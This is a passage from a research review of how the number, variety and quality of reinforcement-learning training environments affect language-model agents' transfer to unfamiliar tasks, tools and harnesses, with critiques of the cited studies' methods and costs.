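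This ability required more than varied tasks. AdA learned much less from tasks drawn at random from the collection than from tasks that a program selected at the edge of its ability. Agents with a simple recurrent memory failed to adapt. Task complexity also mattered, because larger agents gained less from their size when they trained on simpler tasks.

### Language models with unlimited problems

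AdA started from random weights, whereas a language model already has a great deal of knowledge when it starts on its first environment. Zeng and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether more environments help such a model. They wrote 400 environments by hand, covering programming competitions, mathematical operations, optimisation, classical algorithms, logic puzzles and problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. The model has to work out each answer in text, without running code, but the environment can run code, which makes checking easier. For an integration problem, for example, the environment generates a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate. It can then check the model's answer just by differentiating it.

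The environments adjust their difficulty as the model improves. In the sorting environment, a problem at level *d* contains about 3 × 1.1^*d* numbers, so there are 3 numbers at level 0 and about 20 at level 20. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Each environment starts at level 0.
2. The training program records how many rollouts succeed at the environment's hardest current level.
3. After at least 128 rollouts at that level, it checks the success rate. If this is 90% or higher, it adds the next level. Otherwise the hardest level stays the same.
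4. In both cases it starts a new count. It keeps at most four levels in use and drops the easiest when it adds a fifth.

Adaptive difficulty keeps more problems at a level where some rollouts succeed and others fail. Zeng and colleagues compared it with fixed difficulty ranges in sorting and multiplication, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With levels 0 to 1, the model soon mastered all the problems and stopped learning. With levels 0 to 100, most problems were unsuitable for training, and the model learned slowly. Adaptive difficulty kept the highest share of useful problems and led to better results in held-out environments.

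Adjusting the difficulty range separately for each environment is especially useful when there are many of them, because their levels aren't comparable. After 400 steps of training on 256 environments at once, the hardest level in use ranged from 0 to 12 across environments. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covered all of these levels but gave worse results for every model tested.

To study the number of environments, the team held out 50 of the 400 and generated 50 test problems from each. It then made four training collections, each containing all the smaller ones. The smallest had only multiplication. The next added division, sorting and a number game, and a collection of 16 added problems such as finding the shortest path through a network. The largest had 256 environments. The team trained four models on each collection:

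- Qwen2.5-7B-Base, which had only been through pretraining;
- R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1;
- DeepScaleR-1.5B and ProRL-1.5B-v2, which had already had reinforcement learning.

For all four models, training on larger collections of environments led to higher accuracy in the held-out environments. The paper plots these accuracies over the course of training but doesn't list the scores, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

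The experiment can vary the number of environments while keeping the number of problems fixed, because a single environment can generate unlimited new problems. In an ordinary dataset, adding a new kind of problem usually also adds more problems. Here, every model trained on 128 problems per update, with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 51,200 problems over 400 updates. In the smallest collection of environments, all of these were multiplication problems, which adaptive difficulty kept making harder, while in the largest about 200 came from each environment. The models trained on more environments did better without using more problems.

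It is less clear whether the models learned general habits or had practised problems closer to the test. The largest training collection included environments named CountdownEqual, GraphIsomorphism and MinimumWeightedSpanningTree, while the held-out set included CountdownClose, SubgraphIsomorphism and MinimumSpanningTree. Judging by their names, these are very similar problems. A larger collection is more likely to include something similar to any given test environment, so accuracy would rise even if each skill applied only to similar problems. The experiment also used only one collection of each size. The single environment was multiplication, which may be unusually poor preparation for graph problems, and a different one might have done better.

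All the held-out environments also came from the same team and had the same form, with one question and one answer. A model trained on these puzzles doesn't practise using a tool, responding to an unexpected result or recovering from an action it can't undo. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

### Gains on other tests

ProRL-1.5B-v2 had already trained for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems, and its progress had stalled. Zeng and colleagues then trained it on all 400 of their environments for about 1,100 GPU-hours. Its average score rose by 3.37 percentage points on six existing benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic from outside their collection. Continuing the original training for about 3,600 GPU-hours raised the score by only 0.49 points.

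This is better evidence of transfer than the held-out puzzles, because the team didn't design its environments to resemble the benchmarks. But it compares new environments with old data, so it doesn't show how much the number of environments contributed. To show that, the team would have had to run the same test with fewer new environments, say 16. Adaptive difficulty could also account for part of the gain, since the original training used a fixed set of problems. Another team produced the model that continued the original training, so other settings may have differed too.

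A second comparison trained OpenThinker3-1.5B in two separate runs with the same set-up, one on the 400 environments and the other on DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 difficult maths problems. The model had already learned from written solutions but hadn't had reinforcement learning for reasoning. Training on the environments gave scores about 2 points higher on average. The results were better in programming, logic and most of the maths benchmarks, and similar on AIME. Maths problems alone would be expected to help less with programming, but the environments' good results in maths are harder to explain by subject coverage.

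Zeng and colleagues also argue that their approach costs less, since building DeepMath-103K took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours. They don't count the cost of having experts write 400 environments by hand. They tried using leading language models to write environments instead, but had trouble getting clear questions, reliable problem generators and checkers that could handle the varied answers models give.

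### Different kinds of coding problem

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, kept the number of problems fixed and divided them between environments. They used four, all based on short programs:

| Environment | What the model receives | What it has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | A description and examples of inputs and outputs | The program |
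| Abduction | A program and its output | An input that gives that output |
| Deduction | A program and an input | The output |
| Fuzzing | A program and a test of it | An input that makes the test fail |

One run trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 20,000 induction problems, and another trained it on 5,000 problems from each of four environments, including induction. The model trained on all four did better on maths tests, although all its training was about code. On new programming problems, its pass@1 was slightly lower but its pass@10 was higher. The slightly lower pass@1 is to be expected, because induction is the closest of the four to ordinary programming tests and made up only a quarter of this model's training problems. The higher pass@10 suggests that varied training left the model with more ways of approaching a problem.

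The team also compared the mixed set with 25,000 real problems from coding contests. For both Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the 20,000 synthetic problems gave better results in maths and a higher pass@10 in programming. This comparison is less informative about the number of environments because the two sets differed in more than variety. A much larger model wrote the synthetic problems and adjusted their difficulty after seeing attempts at them.

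Difficulty may also explain part of the difference between the two synthetic sets. Sancaktar and colleagues found that their induction problems were mostly easy and that training on them alone hurt performance on medium-difficulty programming problems. Training on the mixed set did not have this effect. Learning to predict a program's output step by step could also help with maths, because it resembles calculation. So the gain may have come from a particular environment, not from having four. Training on each environment alone and on every pair would help separate these explanations.

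In the same study, training Qwen3-8B-Base on 81,000 real coding problems brought little benefit over training on 25,000, and performance levelled off early in both cases. This fits the finding that training on one maths problem could work nearly as well as training on 1,209, and it suggests that developers can't count on more problems of the same kind to keep a model improving.

### Environments with tools

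Puzzles leave out most of what an office agent does. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write 191 environments, with an average of about 19 tools each, in which an agent changes the contents of a simulated system, such as a shop's order records. One model tested each environment with tool calls while another checked whether it behaved correctly, and the team discarded environments that failed too many checks. Programs then scored an agent's work by checking the system's final state, so any sequence of actions that produced the right result could earn full reward.

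The team measured how the number of environments affected Qwen3-4B's scores on two tool-use benchmarks. Scores rose most between 0 and 20 environments and more slowly after that. This curve comes from supervised training, in which the model imitated successful work by a larger one, so it doesn't show how many environments reinforcement learning needs. The amount of training data apparently grew with the number of environments. The full supervised set had about 9,000 recorded attempts from 140 environments, so 20 environments would supply about 1,300. The steep rise at the start also includes the benefit of any training at all, such as learning to format a tool call.

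Song and colleagues tested whether the improvement depended on environments that resembled the test. They ranked their environments by how similar their topics and tools were to those of one benchmark, then trained separately on the most similar half and the least similar half. Both halves improved the model considerably, with only a minor difference between them. This is some evidence that models can benefit from environments that don't closely resemble the test. But even the least similar environments had the same basic form, with tools that read and change a database, and the ranking was based on the environments' descriptions, not the skills they required.

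*EnvFactory* (2026) added reinforcement learning to supervised training on tool-use environments. It tested Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with 50, 75 and 85 environments. All three models did better on a multi-turn tool-use benchmark with more environments. The paper interprets the smaller gain from 75 to 85 environments as diminishing returns. However, that step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first, so the gain would have been smaller even if every environment had been equally useful. The full set had 2,575 tasks, about 30 per environment, and smaller sets would normally have fewer tasks. It is therefore difficult to separate the effect of more varied environments from the effect of more tasks.

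### Whether returns diminish

The returns do diminish, at least when measured per added environment or level. The maze experiment gives the clearest curve. Between 1,000 and 64,000 training mazes, the percentage of unseen mazes solved follows

$$s(N) \approx 68 + 4.9\log_2\frac{N}{1{,}000}$$

where *N* is the number of training mazes. The formula gives 87.6% at 16,000 mazes, and the measured figure was 87.5%. Each doubling added about five points until the agent approached 100%. CoinRun's deeper network gained about five and a half points per doubling up to 4,000 levels and much less afterwards, again because it was close to the maximum. If environments for language models followed the same pattern, each further gain of a given size would require as many new environments as a developer already had.

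We can't yet tell whether adding training environments would keep improving performance on unfamiliar tasks. Each larger collection in *RLVE* improved performance, but one step went from 16 to 256 environments, so the benefit of each added environment could still be shrinking rapidly. In the game experiments, the agents faced new levels of the same game. Unfamiliar software may require skills that no number of similar puzzles would teach, in which case performance could level off well below 100%.

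Cheap environments would make diminishing returns less of a problem. Song and colleagues put the model fees at about $1 per environment and 6 cents per task, so their collection of 191 environments and 7,000 tasks would cost about $640. Most of the prices that Barber and Denain collected are high enough that the same money would buy no more than three tasks. The cheap environments are simplified and may contain errors, but a developer could double the number of environments many times before the cost mattered.

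The choice of environments also matters. *EnvHarness* (2026) compared equal numbers of coding environments from three sources. A model wrote short lessons from its work in them and used these on new problems, with its weights unchanged. It solved 52.1% of the test problems with lessons from existing benchmark environments, 50.4% with lessons from automatically generated ones, and more than either with lessons from environments chosen to target its weaknesses. AdA's poor results with randomly drawn tasks suggest that the choice matters in reinforcement learning too.

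With a fixed training budget, more environments also mean less training in each. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) uses 7,680 training samples per run, with 16 rollouts each, and holds out 30 of its 200 environments. Spreading the samples evenly over the other 170 would leave about 45 per environment. That may be enough to learn a general habit but not a difficult skill from scratch. In *RLVE*, some environments were still at their easiest level after 400 steps of training on 256 environments at once. Adding environments without adding compute could therefore eventually make the model worse.

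Larger models might gain more from variety. The larger version of AdA benefited more from the bigger collection of tasks. When Song and colleagues applied reinforcement learning without supervised training first, scores on one benchmark rose by 2.4 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 4.0 for a 4-billion one and 8.7 for an 8-billion one. However, they didn't vary the number of environments in that test. A frontier model may also already have the general habits that a small model picks up from its first hundred environments. None of the language models trained on different numbers of environments in these studies had more than 8 billion parameters. Sancaktar and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, but only to test the effect of adding synthetic problems.

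The language-model studies also measure only how well a model performs in the test environments without further practice there. Of the main studies, which the table compares, only AdA's tests measured learning speed, and that learning took place in the agent's memory.

| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | Largest model | Result on unseen tests | Meaning of "substitute" tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
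| Cobbe and colleagues, CoinRun | 100 levels to unlimited levels | 256 million steps | Small game-playing networks | Levels solved rose from 67% to 98% with the deeper network | Better first attempts |
| *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* | 200 million or 25 billion tasks | Model size | Under 600 million parameters | Higher scores with more tasks | Better first attempts and faster learning in context |
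| Zeng and colleagues | 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments | Training set-up and problems per update | 7 billion parameters | Higher accuracy in 50 held-out environments with each larger collection | Better first attempts |
| Sancaktar and colleagues | 1 or 4 environments | 20,000 problems | 8 billion parameters | Better at maths; in programming, slightly lower pass@1 but higher pass@10 | Better first attempts |
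| Song and colleagues | Up to 140 environments | Training method, but apparently not the amount of data | 4 billion parameters | Higher tool-use scores, with the fastest gains up to 20 environments | Better first attempts, after supervised training |
| *EnvFactory* | 50, 75 or 85 environments | Training method | 8 billion parameters | Higher tool-use scores with more environments | Better first attempts |

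## Experiments on transfer to unfamiliar tools, rules and interfaces

Zeng and colleagues' models got better at new text puzzles after training on more kinds of puzzle, but every puzzle had one question and one answer. Unfamiliar software also differs in its commands, error messages and rules about what a user can undo. Training environments may have to vary in these ways too to prepare a model for it.

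### What can differ between environments

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three ways to enlarge a training set. Trajectory scaling collects more attempts at the same tasks. Task scaling adds goals, constraints or starting states under the same rules. Environment scaling adds worlds with different rules, where the agent has different actions, observations or feedback. A developer with a simulated online shop could record more attempts to buy a lamp, add tasks for buying other products, or build a simulated bank.

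A generator may produce all three at once, and Zhang and colleagues classify it by its main product. They count Song and colleagues' EnvScaler as environment scaling because it builds tool environments that agents can reuse. A system whose output looks like a new website still counts as task scaling if it only ensures that the buttons work for particular tasks.

They also propose a distance between two environments *E* and *E*′:

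$$d(E,E')=\sup_{\pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H}\mid\pi,E),\ P(z_{1:H}\mid\pi,E')\big)$$

Here *z*₁:_H is the record of *H* steps of observations, actions and feedback, π is a way of acting, and *D* measures the difference between two probability distributions. If no way of acting produces different records in the two environments, the distance is zero and they are the same environment to the agent, even if their code differs.

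This rules out disguised duplicates, but it doesn't measure how much an agent could learn from a difference. For example, two shops that are identical except for their greetings produce different records every time, so if *D* is total variation distance, a common choice, they are as far apart as a shop and a bank. A developer could therefore have thousands of detectably different environments that all exercise the same skills.

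### Five environments tested against each other

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models in one environment and tested them in four others. They used five:

- WebShop, an online shop where the agent searches for products and clicks on them;
- SearchQA, where it answers questions with the help of a search engine;
- TextCraft, a text game about crafting items in Minecraft;
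- ALFWorld, which involves chores in a house described in text;
- BabyAI, a grid of rooms where the agent finds and moves objects.

The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and training used GRPO with eight rollouts per task.

Training transferred well to harder tasks in the same environment. When the larger model was trained only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached when trained on hard ones. Transfer was weaker in SearchQA, where training on easy tasks raised the score on hard ones from 10.4 to 21.1 and training on hard tasks raised it to 27.0. Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks first and hard ones afterwards, although this order gave the best overall score in only five of the ten combinations of model and environment.

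Transfer to other environments was much smaller. The table gives the larger model's average scores out of 100.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
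| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, training raised the score by 41 points in the training environment and by 3.4 points in the others. Over 60% of the total gain in other environments came from tests on BabyAI, where scores rose by 6 to 13 points depending on the training environment. The average gain in the remaining tests was under 2 points. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, so a model may do better there simply by becoming more reliable at choosing an action in the required form.

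The clearest transfer of a skill was from SearchQA to WebShop, where training on SearchQA raised the score by 18 points. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search bar. Afterwards, it searched for the key details and picked out the relevant results. The two environments have different goals, but both require good searches.

### Losses after narrow training

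Training on BabyAI cut the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on BabyAI's list of valid actions and then struggled without one. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. The smaller model's ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5. Each score averages eight attempts per test task, which reduces the effect of luck in testing but not in training, so any one score might move in the other direction if the training were repeated.

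Transfer to ALFWorld was difficult for both models. The environment returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action, so the agent gets no information about what to change. The larger model scored lower after training than before in five of its 20 tests on unfamiliar environments, and two of those five were on ALFWorld.

Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model with reinforcement learning in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. The second round of training mostly preserved performance in the first environment, where the model's score fell by about 2 points on average. The largest fall was 9 points, on TextCraft after training on SearchQA.

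It was less good at preserving abilities the model hadn't practised. The model scored 67.0 on BabyAI before training, 72.9 after training on ALFWorld, and 49.7 after further training on WebShop. A developer who tests only the training environments would miss this loss.

The order of training also affected scores in unfamiliar environments. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a score of 40.6 on TextCraft, compared with 25.0 for the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that starting with the environment that gives more guidance works like an easy-to-hard curriculum.

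Training in the first environment of a pair gave no lasting advantage in the second. In the paper's detailed results, the final score in the second environment was lower than after training there alone in 15 of the 20 pairs, and 2.3 points lower on average across all 20, although the paper reports that it matched or exceeded the results of training there alone. The earlier training might still have sped up early learning, which final scores don't measure.

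Mixing tasks from all five environments in a single run worked about as well as training on the five in turn. Since that run included every environment, it shows that one model can learn all five skills together, but doesn't test whether the mixture would help in a sixth environment.

### Different harnesses for the same tasks

Some of the difficulty of a new environment may come from its interface. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies this separately by varying only the harness while keeping the tasks and underlying environment fixed. Some of these variations would count as new environments under Zhang and colleagues' definition, because renaming a tool changes the actions available to the agent.

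Bai and colleagues divided the harness into five parts: the instructions, the tools, the format of the tools' output, how the harness stores earlier steps, and the working procedure. They made three versions of each part, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The tools had their usual names in the first version, related names in the second, and meaningless names in the third. The second and third versions also included fake tools that did nothing.

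They trained on 18 of the 243 harnesses, chosen so that any two versions of different parts appeared together in exactly two harnesses. They then tested the model on 18 of the remaining harnesses and on Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for coding agents, which they hadn't used in training either. The table gives average scores on three sets of office and computer tasks for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO.

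| Tested in | Before training | After training in one plain harness | After training in 18 harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 unseen combinations | 19.3 | 31.1 | 40.9 |
| Claude Code | 24.5 | 28.6 | 37.2 |

The 18 unseen combinations contained only parts that had appeared in training, so Claude Code is the better test of an unfamiliar harness. In Claude Code, the gain from varied training was about three times the gain from training in the plain harness. Varied training also did little harm to performance in the plain harness. On one benchmark, a 30-billion-parameter model scored 59.6 in the plain harness after varied training and 59.8 after training in that harness alone.

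Adding more harnesses eventually made results worse. With the same training budget, a model trained on all 243 did worse than one trained on the balanced set of 18, even though the 243 included the combinations used in the test. The budget of 4,800 task assignments came to about 267 per harness with 18 harnesses, but only about 20 with 243. The choice of harnesses also mattered. On unseen combinations, a model trained on a random set of 18 scored 47.9 on the main benchmark, compared with 52.8 for the balanced set.

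Part of the benefit may have come from practising in more demanding harnesses, because the plain harness was a weak comparison. Bai and colleagues also trained models in three other single harnesses. The best of these had renamed tools, cluttered output, a short memory and compulsory planning. The model trained in it scored 36.1 in Claude Code, about one point below the model trained in 18 harnesses, but was five points behind on the unseen combinations. A single well-chosen harness can therefore prepare a model well for one particular unfamiliar harness, but variety helps more when the model could face many different ones.

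The team checked whether the model gained just from seeing tasks again. It scored 49.8 on unseen combinations in the main benchmark when it trained on each task for two successive steps in the same harness, and 52.8 when the second step used a similar but different harness. Using four harnesses per task lowered the score to 49.6.

### One detailed simulated company

*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a model can learn from a single elaborate environment, a simulated retailer of computer parts where the agent works in customer support. The environment has 23 tools and more than 2,500 linked records, including orders, warranties and company policies. Some records are incomplete or have conflicting dates. In one task, the agent has to find orders that a customer placed within 30 days after opening a support ticket.

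The team trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks. Experts had written a list of criteria for each task. A second language model judged how many of them each answer met, and the reward was the share met. After one pass through the training tasks, the share of held-out Corecraft tasks on which the model met every criterion rose from 25.4% to 36.8%.

Scores also rose on tests outside Corecraft:

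| Test | What it measures | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Parallel | Calling several functions correctly at once | 91.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Customer service for another retailer | 68.7% | 76.1% | 7.4 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% | 6.8 |

The Toolathlon result is the most interesting because the benchmark's tasks include managing servers and grading coursework, which have little to do with computer parts. The model solved 19 of 108 tasks in all three test runs, up from 10. It also took more turns per task, 33 instead of 28, which could mean it had become more thorough.

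The training used 16,000 attempts, 16 per task, which is few for RLVR. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used about 330 times as many. GLM 4.6 already passed a quarter of the tasks, and the partial rewards must have separated good attempts from bad ones on many of the others, both of which would make learning faster.

Mehta and colleagues attribute the transfer to the environment's quality, diversity and realism. They work for Surge AI, which sells such environments. Their experiment can't show that these properties caused the gains, because it compared the trained model only with the same model before training. They leave comparisons with synthetic tasks, simpler criteria and fewer records to future work. A much cheaper simulated shop might have produced the same gains.

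### Depth and targeted practice

Pandya and colleagues compared shallow and deep copies of Allrecipes and Hugging Face. The shallow copies offered short, separate tasks, while in the deep copies an early action changed what the agent could do later. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate GPT-5.4's successful attempts in either the shallow or the deep copies, then tested it on the live websites.

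On Allrecipes, the score fell from 80% to 75% after training on the shallow copy and rose to 85% after training on the deep one. On Hugging Face, it stayed at 48% with the shallow copy and rose to 65% with the deep one. The Hugging Face test had 37 tasks, so the 17-point difference is about six tasks. If the Allrecipes test was a similar size, the fall after shallow training was only about two tasks, which is weak evidence of harm. The deep tasks were also longer, so some of the benefit may have come from practice at long tasks rather than from a more faithful copy.

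Many of the agent's apparent failures were caused by faults in the environment. On one set of 37 tasks in a simulated forum, the agent went from solving none to solving 36 after the team repaired the interface and sped up page loading. Updating the checker for a simulated chat program raised the share of tasks it could grade from 34% to 99%. Such faults would be especially harmful in RLVR, where an impossible task gives no learning signal and a faulty checker could reward mistakes.

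Pandya and colleagues also identified controls that the model often got wrong, then built environments that varied their appearance enough that memorising one layout wouldn't work. One environment presented date pickers in six basic forms across ten contexts, such as scheduling and insurance. Training on it raised the model's score on unseen kinds of date picker from 34% to 54%. Training on filters for search results raised the score on unseen kinds of filter from 63% to 84%. Training on either control also improved performance with the other.

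Most of these results come from imitation learning. The team used reinforcement learning on about 100 further tasks in each of five simulated applications, and the score on new tasks in the same five applications rose from 58% to 69%. This shows transfer to new tasks, but transfer to new applications wasn't measured.

### How far each test was from training

"Unseen" tests range from a harder task in a familiar shop to an entirely different kind of environment. The table orders the main tests roughly by how much they differ from the training tasks. Scores are before and after training, except in the last row.

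| Study | New in the test | Still familiar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, hard WebShop tasks | Harder tasks | Shop, actions and rules | 17.4 to 77.5 |
| Pandya and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Tasks | Applications | 58% to 69% |
| Pandya and colleagues, date pickers | Form of the control | Choosing a date | 34% to 54% |
| Bai and colleagues, Claude Code | Harness | Kind of task | 24.5 to 37.2 |
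| Mehta and colleagues, τ²-Bench Retail | Tools, records and policies | Customer service | 68.7% to 76.1% |
| Mehta and colleagues, Toolathlon | Tools and most subject areas | Completing office tasks with tools | 18.8% to 25.6% |
| Xi and colleagues, other environments | Actions, rules and subject area | Text exchanged in turns | 3.4 points higher on average |

Gains tend to shrink as the test becomes less like the training environment, but the experiments in the table also differ in model size, training method and test difficulty. For example, GLM 4.6 has about 50 times as many parameters as Xi and colleagues' larger model and had probably seen far more tool use before the experiment began, so its better transfer may be due more to the model than to the environment.

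Except for Xi and colleagues' pairs of environments, the tests measure only a model's first attempts at a new skill, not how quickly it would learn that skill with practice.

### When a familiar format looks like general ability

Suppose a model ruins 20% of its attempts by writing tool calls that the software can't read, and succeeds in half of the rest, for a score of 40%. If training cuts the unreadable calls to 2%, the score rises to 49% on any test with the same format, even if the model plans and reasons no better. The improvement would appear across tests of customer service, server management and coursework, so it could easily be mistaken for an improvement in general agency.

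Developers often give environments a common format. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes systems that put many environments behind a single interface, because differences in actions, observations and rewards make it hard for agents to move between them. This makes training much easier, but a model trained on 100 such environments has practised with only one interface.

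A format control would train a second copy of the model on trivial tasks in the same format, such as looking up one record and reporting it. This copy would get the same number of rollouts and have to produce valid tool calls and final answers, but it wouldn't need to plan. If it gained as much on the outside tests, the complicated environments would have added nothing. Pandya and colleagues came closest to such a control. Their starting model had already learned to operate a browser by imitating a few attempts, and the full training still raised its score from 66.5% to 71.5% on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites. Imitating a few attempts may not have removed every formatting problem, though.

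A second control would vary the format and the rules separately, by testing the trained model on familiar rules in a new format, new rules in a familiar format, and new rules in a new format. Bai and colleagues ran the first of these tests. Xi and colleagues changed both at once, so a low score in a new environment could mean that the model misunderstood the rules or only that it used the wrong commands.

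Training tasks that resemble a benchmark create a similar problem even when the format is new. τ²-Bench Retail is close to Corecraft because both involve looking up orders and applying a shop's policies. When Pandya and colleagues added a simulated code-hosting site to the training mix, the score on GitHub rose from 58.5% to 63.4%, while the average over all the live sites in WebVoyager rose by only 2 points. To check whether resemblance explains the gain, researchers could replace the training environments closest to each test with an equal number of tasks from elsewhere and see how much of the gain remains.

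### Many environments or a few good ones

People who build environments still favour making many of them. *CUA-Gym*, by Wang, Lu and colleagues, provides 32,122 checked tasks across 110 environments for agents that operate computers, or about 290 tasks per environment. Pandya and colleagues argue that a developer gains more by improving existing environments than by adding new ones, and that environments below a certain standard add noise instead of variety.

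Their own results also support adding environments. When they increased the number of recorded attempts in the same worlds from 6,400 to 20,000, the WebVoyager score rose only from 54.8% to 55.6%, and the score on another set of live websites fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. When they increased the number of worlds from two to twelve, WebVoyager scores rose and were highest with all twelve. The average score over their simulated worlds also rose, but this is weaker evidence because each added world was also part of that test.

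The two approaches therefore conflict less than their supporters suggest. The date-picker environment targets a single control, yet it works by showing that control in many forms. Bai and colleagues' best training set was small, but they chose it to cover as many different pairs of features as possible. Both varied something the model had to handle in the test. Adding simulated shops that differ only in their products would increase the number of environments without adding this kind of variety.

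With a fixed budget, adding environments leaves fewer attempts for each, which may explain why 243 harnesses did worse than 18. It also leaves less money for repairs and careful checkers. At the prices that Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly reported, a 1,000-task environment like Corecraft would cost $200,000 to $2 million. Even the lower sum would pay the model fees for tens of thousands of simple environments like Song and colleagues'.

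Nobody has yet compared a large collection of simple environments with Corecraft at equal cost, using the same model and the same outside tests. Both would also need the same number of rollouts, since the cheap collection could otherwise win just by supplying more practice. If training on the simple environments improved Toolathlon scores as much as training on Corecraft, developers would have little reason to pay for realism. But if the benefit levelled off after the first few hundred simple environments, as one might expect if they all involve reading and changing a small database, Corecraft could still be worth its price.

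## What the training and performance of frontier models show

Frontier developers train on far more tasks than the experiments described so far used, but developers of the leading closed models publish little about their tasks. Most published figures are for open-weight models. DeepSeek reports about 85,000 tasks for training agents in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), and Xiaomi lists 320,000 in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) report the number of environments instead of tasks.

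| Training | Environments | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, simulated services | 1,827 | 4,417 |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, repairing software | Tens of thousands | 24,667 |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, web search | Real search tools | 50,275 |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, code | About 120,000 | 120,000 |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, web search | Real search tools | 150,000 |
| *GLM-5*, software engineering | Over 10,000 | Not given |
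| *Nemotron 3 Super*, all subjects | 21 | 37 datasets |

The counts range from 21 to 120,000 mainly because developers define an environment differently. Neither Xiaomi's count nor NVIDIA's measures variety. Xiaomi counts every runnable code task it has prepared, although the model uses the same three tools for all of them, while NVIDIA's 21 environments cover mathematics, code, science, safety, tool use and other areas.

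The number of attempts, or rollouts, is easier to compare. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts Nemotron 3 Super's training at 1.2 million rollouts, less than a quarter of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained Super's larger successor with 16 rollouts per task, the same number DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, but with a batch size of 8,192. Each update therefore used 512 tasks if the batch size counts rollouts, or 8,192 if it counts tasks, compared with 32 for R1-Zero.

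DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on post-training V3.2 as on pretraining it. Other developers appear to have spent less. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) estimated about 5% for Alibaba's Qwen and under 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. (Patel is Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster.) Some developers disclose much less. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, omits the mix of data used in the first two stages of post-training.

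### How developers make environments

Experts design many of the tasks. According to Kourabi and Patel, software engineers typically build a copy of an application, and accountants, doctors or lawyers then describe tasks in it, write the expected solutions and decide what should earn a reward. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a copy of a website such as DoorDash costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. A hundred copies would cost $2 million, and a developer can reuse them for later models.

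Developers mostly build programming tasks from existing software. GitHub holds millions of pull requests (proposed changes to a program), many with a description of the problem and some tests. A pipeline can restore the program to its state before the change and give the model the problem to fix. Kourabi and Patel describe one public pipeline, SWE-rebench, that began with 450,000 pull requests and kept 21,336. For each one it kept, at least one test had to fail before the human programmer's fix and pass afterwards, and the fix could not break any other test. Developers can get more tasks from the same programs by inserting bugs, as Alibaba describes in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). This adds many tasks but little variety, since they all involve repairing code.

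Models can also write whole environments. Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) uses one model to invent tasks and another to attempt them:

1. The inventing model chooses a setting, such as a day spa, and writes a small database, tools for using it, a simple request, a solution and a checker.
2. The system confirms that the checker rejects the starting database and accepts the database after the solution has run.
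3. The second model attempts the task 20 times. The system accepts this first version if at least 80% of the attempts succeed.
4. The inventing model makes the task harder, for example by adding a budget or irrelevant tools, and aims for a lower pass rate at each of four further levels.

GLM-5.1 invented 4,504 tasks in 1,040 settings, with 8,159 different tools. In every setting the agent reads and changes a database, so the settings vary much more in subject than in the kind of work. When Prime Intellect trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on the tasks, the model's average reward on those same tasks rose from 30% to about 70% in roughly 100,000 rollouts. The improvements on outside tests came from a separate experiment in which another model imitated recorded attempts. The tasks would also teach a strong model little, because GLM-5.1 already succeeded in 79% of its attempts at the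 hardest level.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained its model to construct tasks and rewarded it for their difficulty and correctness. DeepSeek also collected cases in which the model had failed the company's employees, and recreated the tools and circumstances so that the model could practise on those cases. This probably makes the practice more useful, but it also directs training towards work that employees already give the model.

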